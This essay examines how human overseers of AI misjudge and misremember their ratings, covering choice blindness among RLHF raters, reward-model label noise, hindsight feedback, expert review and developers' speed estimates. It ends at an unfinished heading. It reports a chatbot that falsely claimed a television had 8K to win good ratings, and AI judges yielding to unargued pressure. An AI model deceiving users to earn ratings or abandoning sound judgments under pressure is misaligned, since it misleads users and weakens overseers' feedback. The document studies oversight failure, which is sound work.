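Intelligence tests have agreed right answers, unlike most opinions about busing or spanking. Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020), in *Motivated False Memory*, used one to study how people remember their successes and failures. According to the 2018 draft, 1,143 people in Singapore and Beijing took the test and returned several months later. They then saw six questions with the correct answers, four from the original test and two new ones. For each, they said whether they had got it right, got it wrong or never seen it, or that they couldn't remember. In Singapore they gained a dollar for each accurate memory and lost one for each false memory, while "I don't remember" cost nothing.

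In the Singapore group, people remembered about 26% of their wrong answers as right, but only 5% to 6% of their right answers as wrong. They were also more likely to say they had forgotten or never seen a question if they had got it wrong. When shown the two new questions, 56% and 63% claimed to have answered them correctly.

Chew and colleagues argue that people distort their memories to keep up their confidence. They found that false memories of success were more common among people with a strong preference for immediate rewards, as their theory predicts. *We misremember our past decisions to seem more disciplined* (Corvinus University of Budapest, 2026) reports that people with this preference were also more likely to remember their past choices about money as more patient than they had been. This is hard to explain if people were simply deciding again rather than recalling their earlier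 choice, since an impatient person would then remember an impatient choice.

But much of the pattern in the test results could arise without any such motive. The average participant answered more than 55 of the 60 questions correctly, and in Singapore between 59% and 87% had got each of the four repeated questions right. Someone who recognised a question but had forgotten whether they got it right would usually be correct to guess that they had, and would earn money by doing so. Chew and colleagues acknowledge this explanation but reply that it can't account for the link with impatience. Both explanations could be true, since people may fill most gaps in their memory with a reasonable guess and some may lean towards a flattering one.

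### Overseers whose standards have improved

If raters' memories work like the players', a rater who has adopted a stricter standard, such as looking for a source before approving an answer, may recall having applied it from the start. They would then name too few of their earlier ratings when asked which ones need another look. As raters improve, their present judgment differs more from their old judgment and becomes a worse guide to what they did.

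This is an inference from games and attitude studies, none of which involved people judging AI, and the evidence is mixed. Learning about the symmetry in the grid game clearly improved people's play but did not change how many early mistakes they recalled. The box game showed the expected effect, but it was small when averaged over the whole game. The attitude studies found much larger shifts, though recalling an opinion on busing differs from recalling which answer one approved.

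Players recalled about 66% of their choices correctly, but this overstates how much they remembered. If they guessed at random among the three boxes whenever they didn't remember a choice, they would have needed to remember only about half of their choices to reach that rate. In the third experiment, players were more confident when they were right (an average rating of 61) than when they were wrong (47), so a rater could start by rechecking the judgments they feel least sure about. This would work imperfectly, because players were also more confident about correctly recalled successes (64) than about correctly recalled failures (59).

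The danger probably also depends on the kind of judgment. Someone who compares hundreds of pairs of answers, at a few seconds each, is much like a player choosing boxes. People who spend weeks in meetings deciding whether to release a model are unlikely to forget whether they said yes. They could still misremember how worried they were, or how strict they thought their test was, since those are closer to attitudes than to choices.

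Showing people their old judgments can correct a faulty memory, but it may also pull their current judgments back towards the old ones, and people can't be relied on to notice when the record is wrong. In *Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs* (Wolfe, Williams and colleagues, 2024), some people who had changed their minds after reading an article were asked to confirm their old beliefs before reporting their current ones. They reported current beliefs closer to their old ones than people who skipped that step. A rater who rereads an old lenient rating might likewise drift back towards it, so it may be safer to judge the item afresh before looking. In a second experiment, the researchers showed some people a false record that gave the opposite of their original belief about gun control, and 80% accepted it as accurate. This resembles choice blindness, in which people fail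 to notice that a choice presented as their own is not the one they made.

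## People rating AI answers who did not notice a swapped choice

The term "choice blindness" comes from an experiment that used a card trick. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, 15 times each. On three of those turns, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand them the face they had rejected, and the participants then explained why they had chosen it.

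People objected at the time to only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Counting every later sign of suspicion, the researchers put detection at no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to look at the photographs noticed somewhat more swaps than those with two or five seconds, but they noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones.

Independent raters found participants' explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for faces they had actually chosen. Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn.

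A false record can also affect what people believe later. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom (2008) found that participants often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier studies in which people came to like the rejected option more after it was presented to them as their own choice. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) reports that the effect has appeared with consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

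### The same trick with AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice a swapped choice when they compare AI answers, as raters do for RLHF. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI answers from a public dataset and picked the better answer in each pair. After half of the pairs, following a 0.8-second pause, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. Four of these ten pages showed the answer the worker had rejected. The pages had no "A" or "B" label and did not show the other answer.

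Workers detected 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Of the 50 workers, 39 missed all four of their swaps, and the other 11 caught only 41% of theirs.

One question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A worker chose an answer explaining that the planet Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and came to be associated with the Devil. The rejected answer described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. When the page presented this answer as the worker's choice, the worker called it "specific and accurate" and praised the line about brightness.

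Wu sorted the 200 explanations by which answer they described:

| What the explanation contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the answer they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Points that matched the answer they really chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Points that matched the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Workers therefore clearly defended the false record about a fifth of the time. In 69 cases they described their real choice, although that answer was no longer on the page. Wu takes this as a sign that they remembered it without realising that anything had changed. They may also have started typing without rereading the page, or noticed the swap and not mentioned it.

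### Noticing without saying so

Many people keep quiet about a swap, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). The study ran two experiments with 64 people in total, one with colour photographs and the other with faces. Each person saw eight swaps and had five seconds to look at each swapped picture before explaining the choice. In the first experiment, people reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later told people that some pictures had been swapped and asked which ones, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported.

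Ten of the 41 people in that experiment never mentioned the swaps, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others had assumed they pressed the wrong key. People's pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened after swaps they did not report.

The results for faces were weaker. People later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, and about a third of the pictures they named as swapped had not been. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the unreported swaps. This estimate relies on memory, and some people may have worked out which pictures had been swapped only after learning about the trick. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment showed that participants were not merely afraid to speak up.

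Some people in Wu's study may have noticed a swap without saying so at the time. In a questionnaire at the end, nine of the 39 people who had missed every swap described the manipulation. Grassi and colleagues also counted an explanation as a report of a swap if it clearly referred to the original choice. Under that rule, some of Wu's 69 cases would count too, so the detection rate could be as high as 43.5%. But 30 of the 50 workers never showed any sign of noticing.

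A rater who notices a false record but says nothing leaves it uncorrected, so silent noticing does not increase $r$, the share of exposed errors that overseers recognise in the earlier model of accumulating errors. But the right remedy depends on why the record went uncorrected. If raters notice swaps but assume they are a glitch, warning them that records can be wrong and giving them a button to dispute one may be enough. This would do little for raters who can't tell that the answer has changed.

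Raters would also sometimes be wrong to dispute a choice. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action.

### From swapped answers to real mistakes

Nobody deliberately swaps raters' choices in ordinary work, although a software fault can have a similar effect, as a scoring bug did in the UltraFeedback preference dataset. More importantly, the workers in Wu's experiment had done nothing wrong, but the record of their choices was false. An overseer who needs to correct a misjudgment instead has an accurate record of a bad judgment.

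If people can find reasons for an answer they rejected a moment ago, as in Wu's study, they can probably find reasons for a bad answer they really did choose. This may even be easier, because the answer they are shown matches their memory. Asking raters to review and explain their past choices could then produce many convincing defences and very few corrections. This is an inference, since no one in the study reviewed a real mistake.

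The failure also happened within seconds, when Wu's workers had just read both answers, unlike the memory errors in the grid and box games, where people filled gaps after a few minutes. A rater who comes back after a month would remember less that could contradict a false record, but might also be less attached to the choice.

The sample was small, and the materials probably made swaps hard to spot. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, so many of the pairs were presumably close calls. A rater with no strong preference has little reason to object when the other answer appears. Professional rating platforms also often keep both answers on screen. People seem to notice more when they care about the subject, and Wu cites a study of moral attitudes in which participants caught between a third and a half of the changes.

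### AI models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, so Wu ran a version of the test on 15 models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model picked the better answer in each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. In a calm follow-up message, Wu then told the model it had chosen the other answer and asked it to explain further.

Nine models accepted the false record in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. The models had an advantage over people because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the text they were working from. Wu therefore repeated the test but had the models initially give a choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its real choice was still in the text. The rate also rose significantly in three other models, stayed near zero in six, and fell in one.

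Wu concludes that models catch false records by matching text rather than by monitoring themselves. This explanation fits DeepSeek-R1 better than it fits the six models that did well without their reasons. Written reasons can make a false record much easier to catch, at least for some models. Wu didn't test whether human raters would also benefit from seeing reasons they had written when they made the choice.

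Most of the models were much worse at resisting pressure. In another version, the message correctly stated the model's choice but added, without any argument, that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models that Wu tested properly, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. A company that replaced its raters with these models would have judges that can usually identify their own choices but abandon them when someone objects.

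*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar gap between reacting to a change and mentioning it. The researchers replaced a word or phrase in the output of 19 models and let the models continue. Depending on the model, they flagged that something was off in between 1% and 46% of replies, and they almost never stated that a word had been substituted. Yet measures of how unexpected the text was rose after the substitution in all 19 models, much as people's pupils widened at swaps they never mentioned.

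### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wrong labels that nobody catches become training data for the reward model. To measure the damage, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in a set of 160,800 human comparisons, then trained two small reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and one with 2 billion.

Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, or how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few people would investigate. The reward signal, which Wu measures as how much higher the preferred answer scores than the other on average, shrank much faster. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved it for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the larger one.

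Some arithmetic shows how the two measures come apart. Suppose people prefer the better of two answers with probability $p$, and a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is then reversed at random. In the training data, the better answer wins with probability

$$p' = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p)$$

As long as $p$ is above 50% and fewer than half of the labels are reversed, $p'$ is also above 50%. A reward model that fits the data perfectly will therefore still rank the better answer first, and its accuracy won't change. But the better answer's lead in score is $\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$, which shrinks as $p'$ approaches 50%. The last column of the table applies this to a pair where $p$ is 90%.

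| Labels reversed | Measured fall in accuracy, smaller model | Calculated share of the lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 69% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 48% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 30% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0% |

The formula is only a rough guide. It implies that the lead should halve by the time 25% of the labels are wrong, but the larger model's lead halved only at 33%. Reward models used in real products are usually larger still and may tolerate more errors.

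A smaller lead isn't necessarily harmful, because halving every score would leave every ranking unchanged. But with 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model reversed its ranking of about 11% of test pairs. Accuracy barely changed because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and disappeared when half were wrong. Even then, the damaged model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

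Which labels are wrong matters as well as how many. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers scored closest nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Raters also seem most likely to err on close calls, but this was an extreme test, since real raters would get only some of them wrong.

Wu left the test set labels untouched, so the accuracy check was more informative than it would often be in practice. If the same raters label both the training and test data, a mistake they share, like the robot's false grasps, will appear in both, and a reward model that copies it will be scored as correct.

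Developers could detect random label errors by comparing a suspect reward model with one trained on labels known to be clean, though a developer who already had clean labels would have little need for the suspect ones. In Wu's tests, this comparison detected a 10% error rate 64% of the time and a 20% error rate every time.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Wu's experiment doesn't show how often ordinary labels are wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, come closer by looking for raters who gave different scores to the same thing. In one dataset, PRISM, a person rated the same exchange three times. A user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, and the person's scores were 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Scores differed by at least 15 points in about one in five of the 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges where the same person rated both.

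At least one of the three scores for "Hello" must misstate the rater's opinion of the reply, unless that opinion changed. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the rater had no real opinion and gave a number because the task required one. If so, the rater has no earlier judgment to recognise or correct. The contradiction is visible only because the dataset happened to contain repeats, which blind re-rating uses to reveal such contradictions.

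Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to AI systems. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority view on whether a request was harmful. They report that leaving out the less consistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

That figure may be too high. In the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) had labels that flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters. Another 11 flipped when the panels came only from the less consistent half. The total is 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two. Li and colleagues also deliberately filled the dataset with borderline requests, where a few votes can change the result, so a more typical set would probably produce fewer flips.

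It's also unclear whether the consistent raters were better. Ghafouri and colleagues called raters inconsistent if their scores for requests on the same theme, such as privacy or child harm, varied a lot compared with random sets of their own scores. But requests on a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones could look inconsistent, while someone who gives them all the same score would look perfectly consistent. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the labels stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

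## Ratings of AI advice before and after the outcome is known

A rater who gives the same reply scores of 10, 50 and 100 can't tell from the scores alone which one was right, but the outcome sometimes shows it. For example, a customer who buys a product on a chatbot's recommendation soon finds out whether the recommendation was true, and can then rate the advice again.

In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people each visited an online store with three products and had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The store hid the products' features, so people had to ask a chatbot about them. They then bought a product or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

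Half the people used a chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation (the immediate-feedback chatbot). The other half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome (the hindsight chatbot).

| | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
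| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Utility measures how well the customer did. It is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

The two chatbots looked equally good from the first ratings alone. The later drop for the immediate-feedback chatbot probably didn't come from asking people twice, because ratings of the hindsight chatbot barely changed. The averages may understate how strongly learning of a bad outcome affected people, since they include those who bought nothing and so learned nothing new.

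### How false advice earned good ratings

In one of the paper's examples, a simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C have it and cost $1,860 and $1,438. B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't specify the resolution. The immediate-feedback chatbot recommended B and said it had 8K, so the customer bought it. The hindsight chatbot recommended C. Buying C gives a utility of 1, buying A gives 0.77, and buying a television without 8K gives −1.

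The customer can't see the resolution, so a false answer sounds as good as a true one, and here it also came with a lower price. If customers rate both answers equally, or prefer the false one, training will not discourage the falsehood. People in the study seem to have had little information to judge by. Their first ratings of the immediate-feedback chatbot had no significant relationship to how well they had actually done, while their first ratings of the hindsight chatbot did have one.

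During training, a larger language model played the customers in place of humans and chose between pairs of stores. In all ten scenarios checked, its choice matched the majority choice of 30 people. In one set of simulations, training on immediate feedback produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a utility of −0.71. Training with simulated outcomes produced a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18.

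Training on immediate feedback about shopping also made one model worse at a task outside shopping. Before training, it could tell invented answers from real ones 57% of the time. This fell to 50% after training on immediate feedback, compared with 58% after training with simulated outcomes.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. Foresight value is the utility a person expects, given what they believe at the end of the conversation. Hindsight value is the utility expected under a world model, which predicts what will happen and which developers can keep apart from the conversation. In simplified form,

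$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P_W(s)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as television B having 8K, and $U(s)$ is how well the customer does if $s$ is true. The customer's belief after the conversation is $b(s)$, and the world model's probability is $P_W(s)$.

Suppose the chatbot has made a customer 95% sure that television B has 8K, while a world model that uses only the product listing gives a 10% chance. If a television with 8K is worth 1 and one without it is worth −1, buying B has a foresight value of 0.90 and a hindsight value of −0.80. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by sounding more certain, but it can raise the hindsight value only by getting the customer to make a better choice.

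### Where simulated outcomes could mislead

Liang and colleagues argue that a world model's errors are less dangerous than a customer's false beliefs, because the chatbot can't influence the model's errors and so gains nothing by trying. When they replaced the large world model with a much smaller one, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But errors that the chatbot can't influence can still do harm. If a world model wrongly assumed that televisions with unspecified resolution usually have 8K, its simulated outcomes would consistently favour bad recommendations. If developers let the world model use the conversation as evidence, the chatbot's false claims could also shape the simulated outcomes.

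Outcomes can also fail to reveal bad advice. In a failure case from the paper, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The hindsight chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it. The racks would adjust as promised, so the customer would have no reason to complain. Real outcomes have the same weakness, because they usually show only what followed from the choice a person made, not what another choice would have led to.

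Some consequences arrive too late for a short simulation. Suppose each step into the future counts $\gamma$ times as much as the step before, and that rewards at each step lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Stopping after $N$ steps can then change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards differ by at most one point, this limit is 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 points after 50. Checking whether a television has 8K resolution takes one step, but checking advice about a career or a medical treatment may take many.

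In the shopping study, the outcome showed whether the chatbot had told the truth. In other fields, outcomes depend partly on luck, so sound investment advice can lose money. A customer who marks down sound advice because it lost money shows outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result rather than by what was known when it was made. Hindsight value avoids this in principle by averaging over many possible outcomes, but a real customer sees only one.

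### Better judgments and worse memories

Learning the outcome helped these shoppers but misled people in the hindsight bias experiments because the two groups had different tasks. The shoppers had to say how good the advice was, and whether the product met their requirement is strong evidence about that. People in the memory experiments had to say what they had thought earlier, and a later event is no evidence about that. The same news can therefore improve someone's judgment of the advice and distort their memory of how they first judged it.

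Liang and colleagues didn't ask anyone to recall their first rating, but earlier findings suggest how the shoppers might have remembered it. In the studies of students' views on spanking, memories of an old opinion moved about 75% of the way towards the new one. If the shoppers' memories had moved as far, they would have remembered an average first rating of 2.92 instead of 3.74. They would then have thought their opinion had fallen by about a quarter of a point, when it had fallen by more than a full point.

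The researchers could identify the error in the first rating only because they had recorded both ratings. A company that collected ratings only after the outcome was known could train a better chatbot, but it wouldn't learn how misleading its earlier ratings had been.

### Noticing an error without revising a rating

Overseers often receive someone else's assessment instead of learning the outcome, and that assessment increasingly comes from an AI. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studies how people respond to assessments from an AI system of the same name, which scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

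The researchers had replaced some of EduPanel's scores with wrong ones, at least two points from the originals, and analyzed 26 of these planted errors. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. Experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct scores 10%. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest the scale allows.

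Experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 17% of their 960 ratings where EduPanel was right and 21% of their 312 ratings where it was wrong. These similar rates don't necessarily mean that experts couldn't tell good advice from bad, since an expert who notices that the AI is wrong should usually leave their own score alone. Nearly all the changes made where EduPanel was right were constructive by the researchers' count. Where it was wrong, only 17% of the changes moved towards the planted score and away from the correct one, or about 11 of the 312 ratings.

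On items where the experts saw EduPanel's real scores, their own average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, so about five-sixths of it remained. Even this improvement is uncertain, because no comparison group scored the videos twice without AI and because one researcher set the correct scores after reading EduPanel's comments. When Dong and colleagues instead used several versions of the experts' own consensus from before they saw the AI as the correct scores, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

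In the earlier model of accumulating errors, $c$ is the share of recognised errors that overseers repair. Experts who recognise a mistake but don't change their score reduce $c$. We can't tell from the study how often this happened, because the experts reported whether they agreed with the AI, not whether they thought their own score was wrong.

Some experts also could not tell who was right. In a video on cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but to use EduPanel's comment, a reviewer without that knowledge would have to look the matter up or take the AI's word for it.

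### Checking an AI's answers by conversation and research

Two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggest that looking the matter up may not be enough. In both, the researchers told people that an AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People gave a probability for each answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about it, and then gave a new probability. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

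The AI's initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, so they would have done slightly better by always copying the AI. The probability they assigned to the AI's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They were somewhat sensitive to its mistakes, since the average shift would take someone who began at 50% to 82% when the AI was right and to 69% when it was wrong.

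People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working with models that are more consistent or better at deceiving people.

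Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, they did better than the others when the AI was wrong. This resembles the finding that neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias after listing a reason for each possible diagnosis. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the arguments did not significantly affect how much people improved.

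The second study gave people far more time, with 106 freelancers each answering 48 questions over several weeks. They gave a probability before seeing an answer from GPT-4, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of web research. The AI was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, but they ended with 73% of questions right, compared with 74% for the other half.

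On average, doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among a later group of freelancers who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A freelancer who confirms several true statements in an AI's explanation may grow more confident in its conclusion without checking the step that is wrong.

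That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it. The web pages people found may have seemed to support the wrong answer, and no randomly assigned group researched the questions without first seeing the AI's view. A separate group of ten people worked without AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing the answers held good researchers back, but its results are a reason to test the idea.

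The AI influenced people much more in these studies than EduPanel influenced the experts. One likely reason is that the experts had teaching experience and had scored every video themselves, while the people answering questions about law and Lojban were close to guessing. If so, an AI's opinion most influences people who know too little to check it.

### Judgments that never meet an outcome

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested directly how much a clear outcome matters. In one of their four experiments, students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for one answer to each. On the first four questions, the AI was always right for some students and always wrong for others. About half the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, the AI argued against the correct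 answer that the student had been most confident about.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the correct answers | 67% adopted its wrong answer | 21% adopted its wrong answer |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers relied much less on the AI with the bad record. Among students who didn't see them, the AI's record made no significant difference to their reliance. But two-thirds of the students who had seen the AI get everything right then gave up a correct answer when it argued against it. They had learned how reliable the AI had been, but a past record doesn't show whether the next argument is sound.

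In another of the experiments, students who never saw the correct answers still rated the always-wrong AI as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they were about equally likely to follow either one's advice. On a final question they felt unsure about, 89% adopted the always-wrong AI's answer and 90% adopted the always-right AI's answer.

A clear, prompt outcome seems to move people's judgments in the right direction more reliably than an AI's opinion does, or than their own research does when they already know that opinion. Most people who judge AI don't get such an outcome. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice may take a long time to appear, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that some historical and political questions are never settled. A paid rater comparing two answers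 is even less likely to see the outcome, because any consequences happen to somebody else.

Even when an outcome is clear to the user, the developer may never learn of it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. In about 50 cases, users had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that the AI had drafted or coached them on, and many said they regretted it immediately. In about 50 others, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distorted accounts of reality. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

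These cases make up well under one in a thousand conversations, but the count includes only people who mentioned what had happened in the same conversation, and someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with the potential for this kind of harm. Developers sometimes train on such ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A user who approves a draft, sends it and later regrets it has no particular reason to go back and change the rating.

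## Developers' estimates of how much AI sped them up

The shoppers could correct their first ratings because they could see whether the product had the feature they needed. Programmers who finish a task with AI help know how long it took, but they don't find out how long it would have taken without AI. METR, a non-profit research institute that tests AI systems, has measured how wrong programmers can be about this.

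### A trial with early-2025 tools

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task.

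Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took an average of two hours each. Developers could ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The researchers also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. These predictions were even further off, with the economists expecting an average time saving of 39% and the machine-learning specialists 38%.

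The 19% comes from fitting the equation

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta\,A + \delta \log F$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and $F$ is the developer's own prediction of the time without AI. The effect of AI on time is $e^{\beta} - 1$. Including $F$ matters because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and simply comparing the average times would have put the slowdown at 34%. Developers reported their own working times, but the lengths of their screen recordings gave nearly the same result.

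The study tested early 2025 tools with experts working on code they knew very well, so it provides little evidence about whether AI speeds up programmers today. The mismatch between developers' estimates of AI's effect on their speed and the measured effect is more likely to remain relevant.

### Why doing the work did not reveal the error

If a developer spent 119 minutes on a task with AI and believed that AI had cut the time by 20%, they thought the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI. The trial's average effect implies 100 minutes. The developer's own log recorded the 119 minutes, but nobody could look up how long the same task would have taken without AI, because no developer did a task both ways.

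The developers could have compared their tasks done with AI to those done without it, but each had only about 15 tasks in total. Based on a rough calculation from the trial's confidence interval, a developer who made this comparison and adjusted properly for difficulty would have about a 29% chance of seeing a speed-up even if AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%. One person would need nearly 400 tasks, or about 800 hours of work, to have an 80% chance of detecting the slowdown. In the trial, a quarter of the developers appeared to be faster with AI, which is roughly what chance would produce if AI slowed them all equally.

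In the earlier model of accumulating errors, $o$ is the share of errors that evidence exposes. Here, $o$ is close to zero for a developer working alone, so a good memory and an open mind would hardly help. Pooling the tasks of all 16 developers exposed an error that none of them could reliably have found from their own work.

The developers could partly predict how long tasks would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. They also seem to have known where AI would help most, since the slowdown shrank as the predicted saving grew and disappeared on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of the time. These subgroups are small, but they suggest that developers could rank tasks by how much AI would help, even though they greatly overestimated the help on all of them.

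One possible reason is that working with AI can feel easier. In the screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead, they wrote instructions to the AI, waited for it and reviewed its output, and they were idle slightly more. Some said the work took less effort, though another noticed no difference. Someone who remembers a task as easy may assume that it was also quick. The trial didn't test this explanation. Forgetting may also have contributed, since some exit interviews took place up to six weeks after a developer's last task.

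The misjudgment may have caused some of the slowdown. Developers who noticed that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it, but in the recordings that the researchers examined, developers used AI on about five out of six tasks where they were allowed to. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. That may have been reasonable, because easier work can be worth the extra time, but their estimates of the time saved were still wrong.

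The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that AI tools take longer to learn than people expect. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, and the only one with over 50 hours of experience using it was faster with AI. According to Willison, Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience than these developers. Rush added that heavy AI use might make people slower without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

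Willison's evidence later weakened. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience, telling the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down, and Becker and colleagues note that adding this developer to the experienced group would reduce the group's apparent speed-up from roughly 25% to zero. In any case, a steep learning curve would help explain why AI slowed people down, but not why they thought it had sped them up.

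### A follow-up that developers' beliefs undermined

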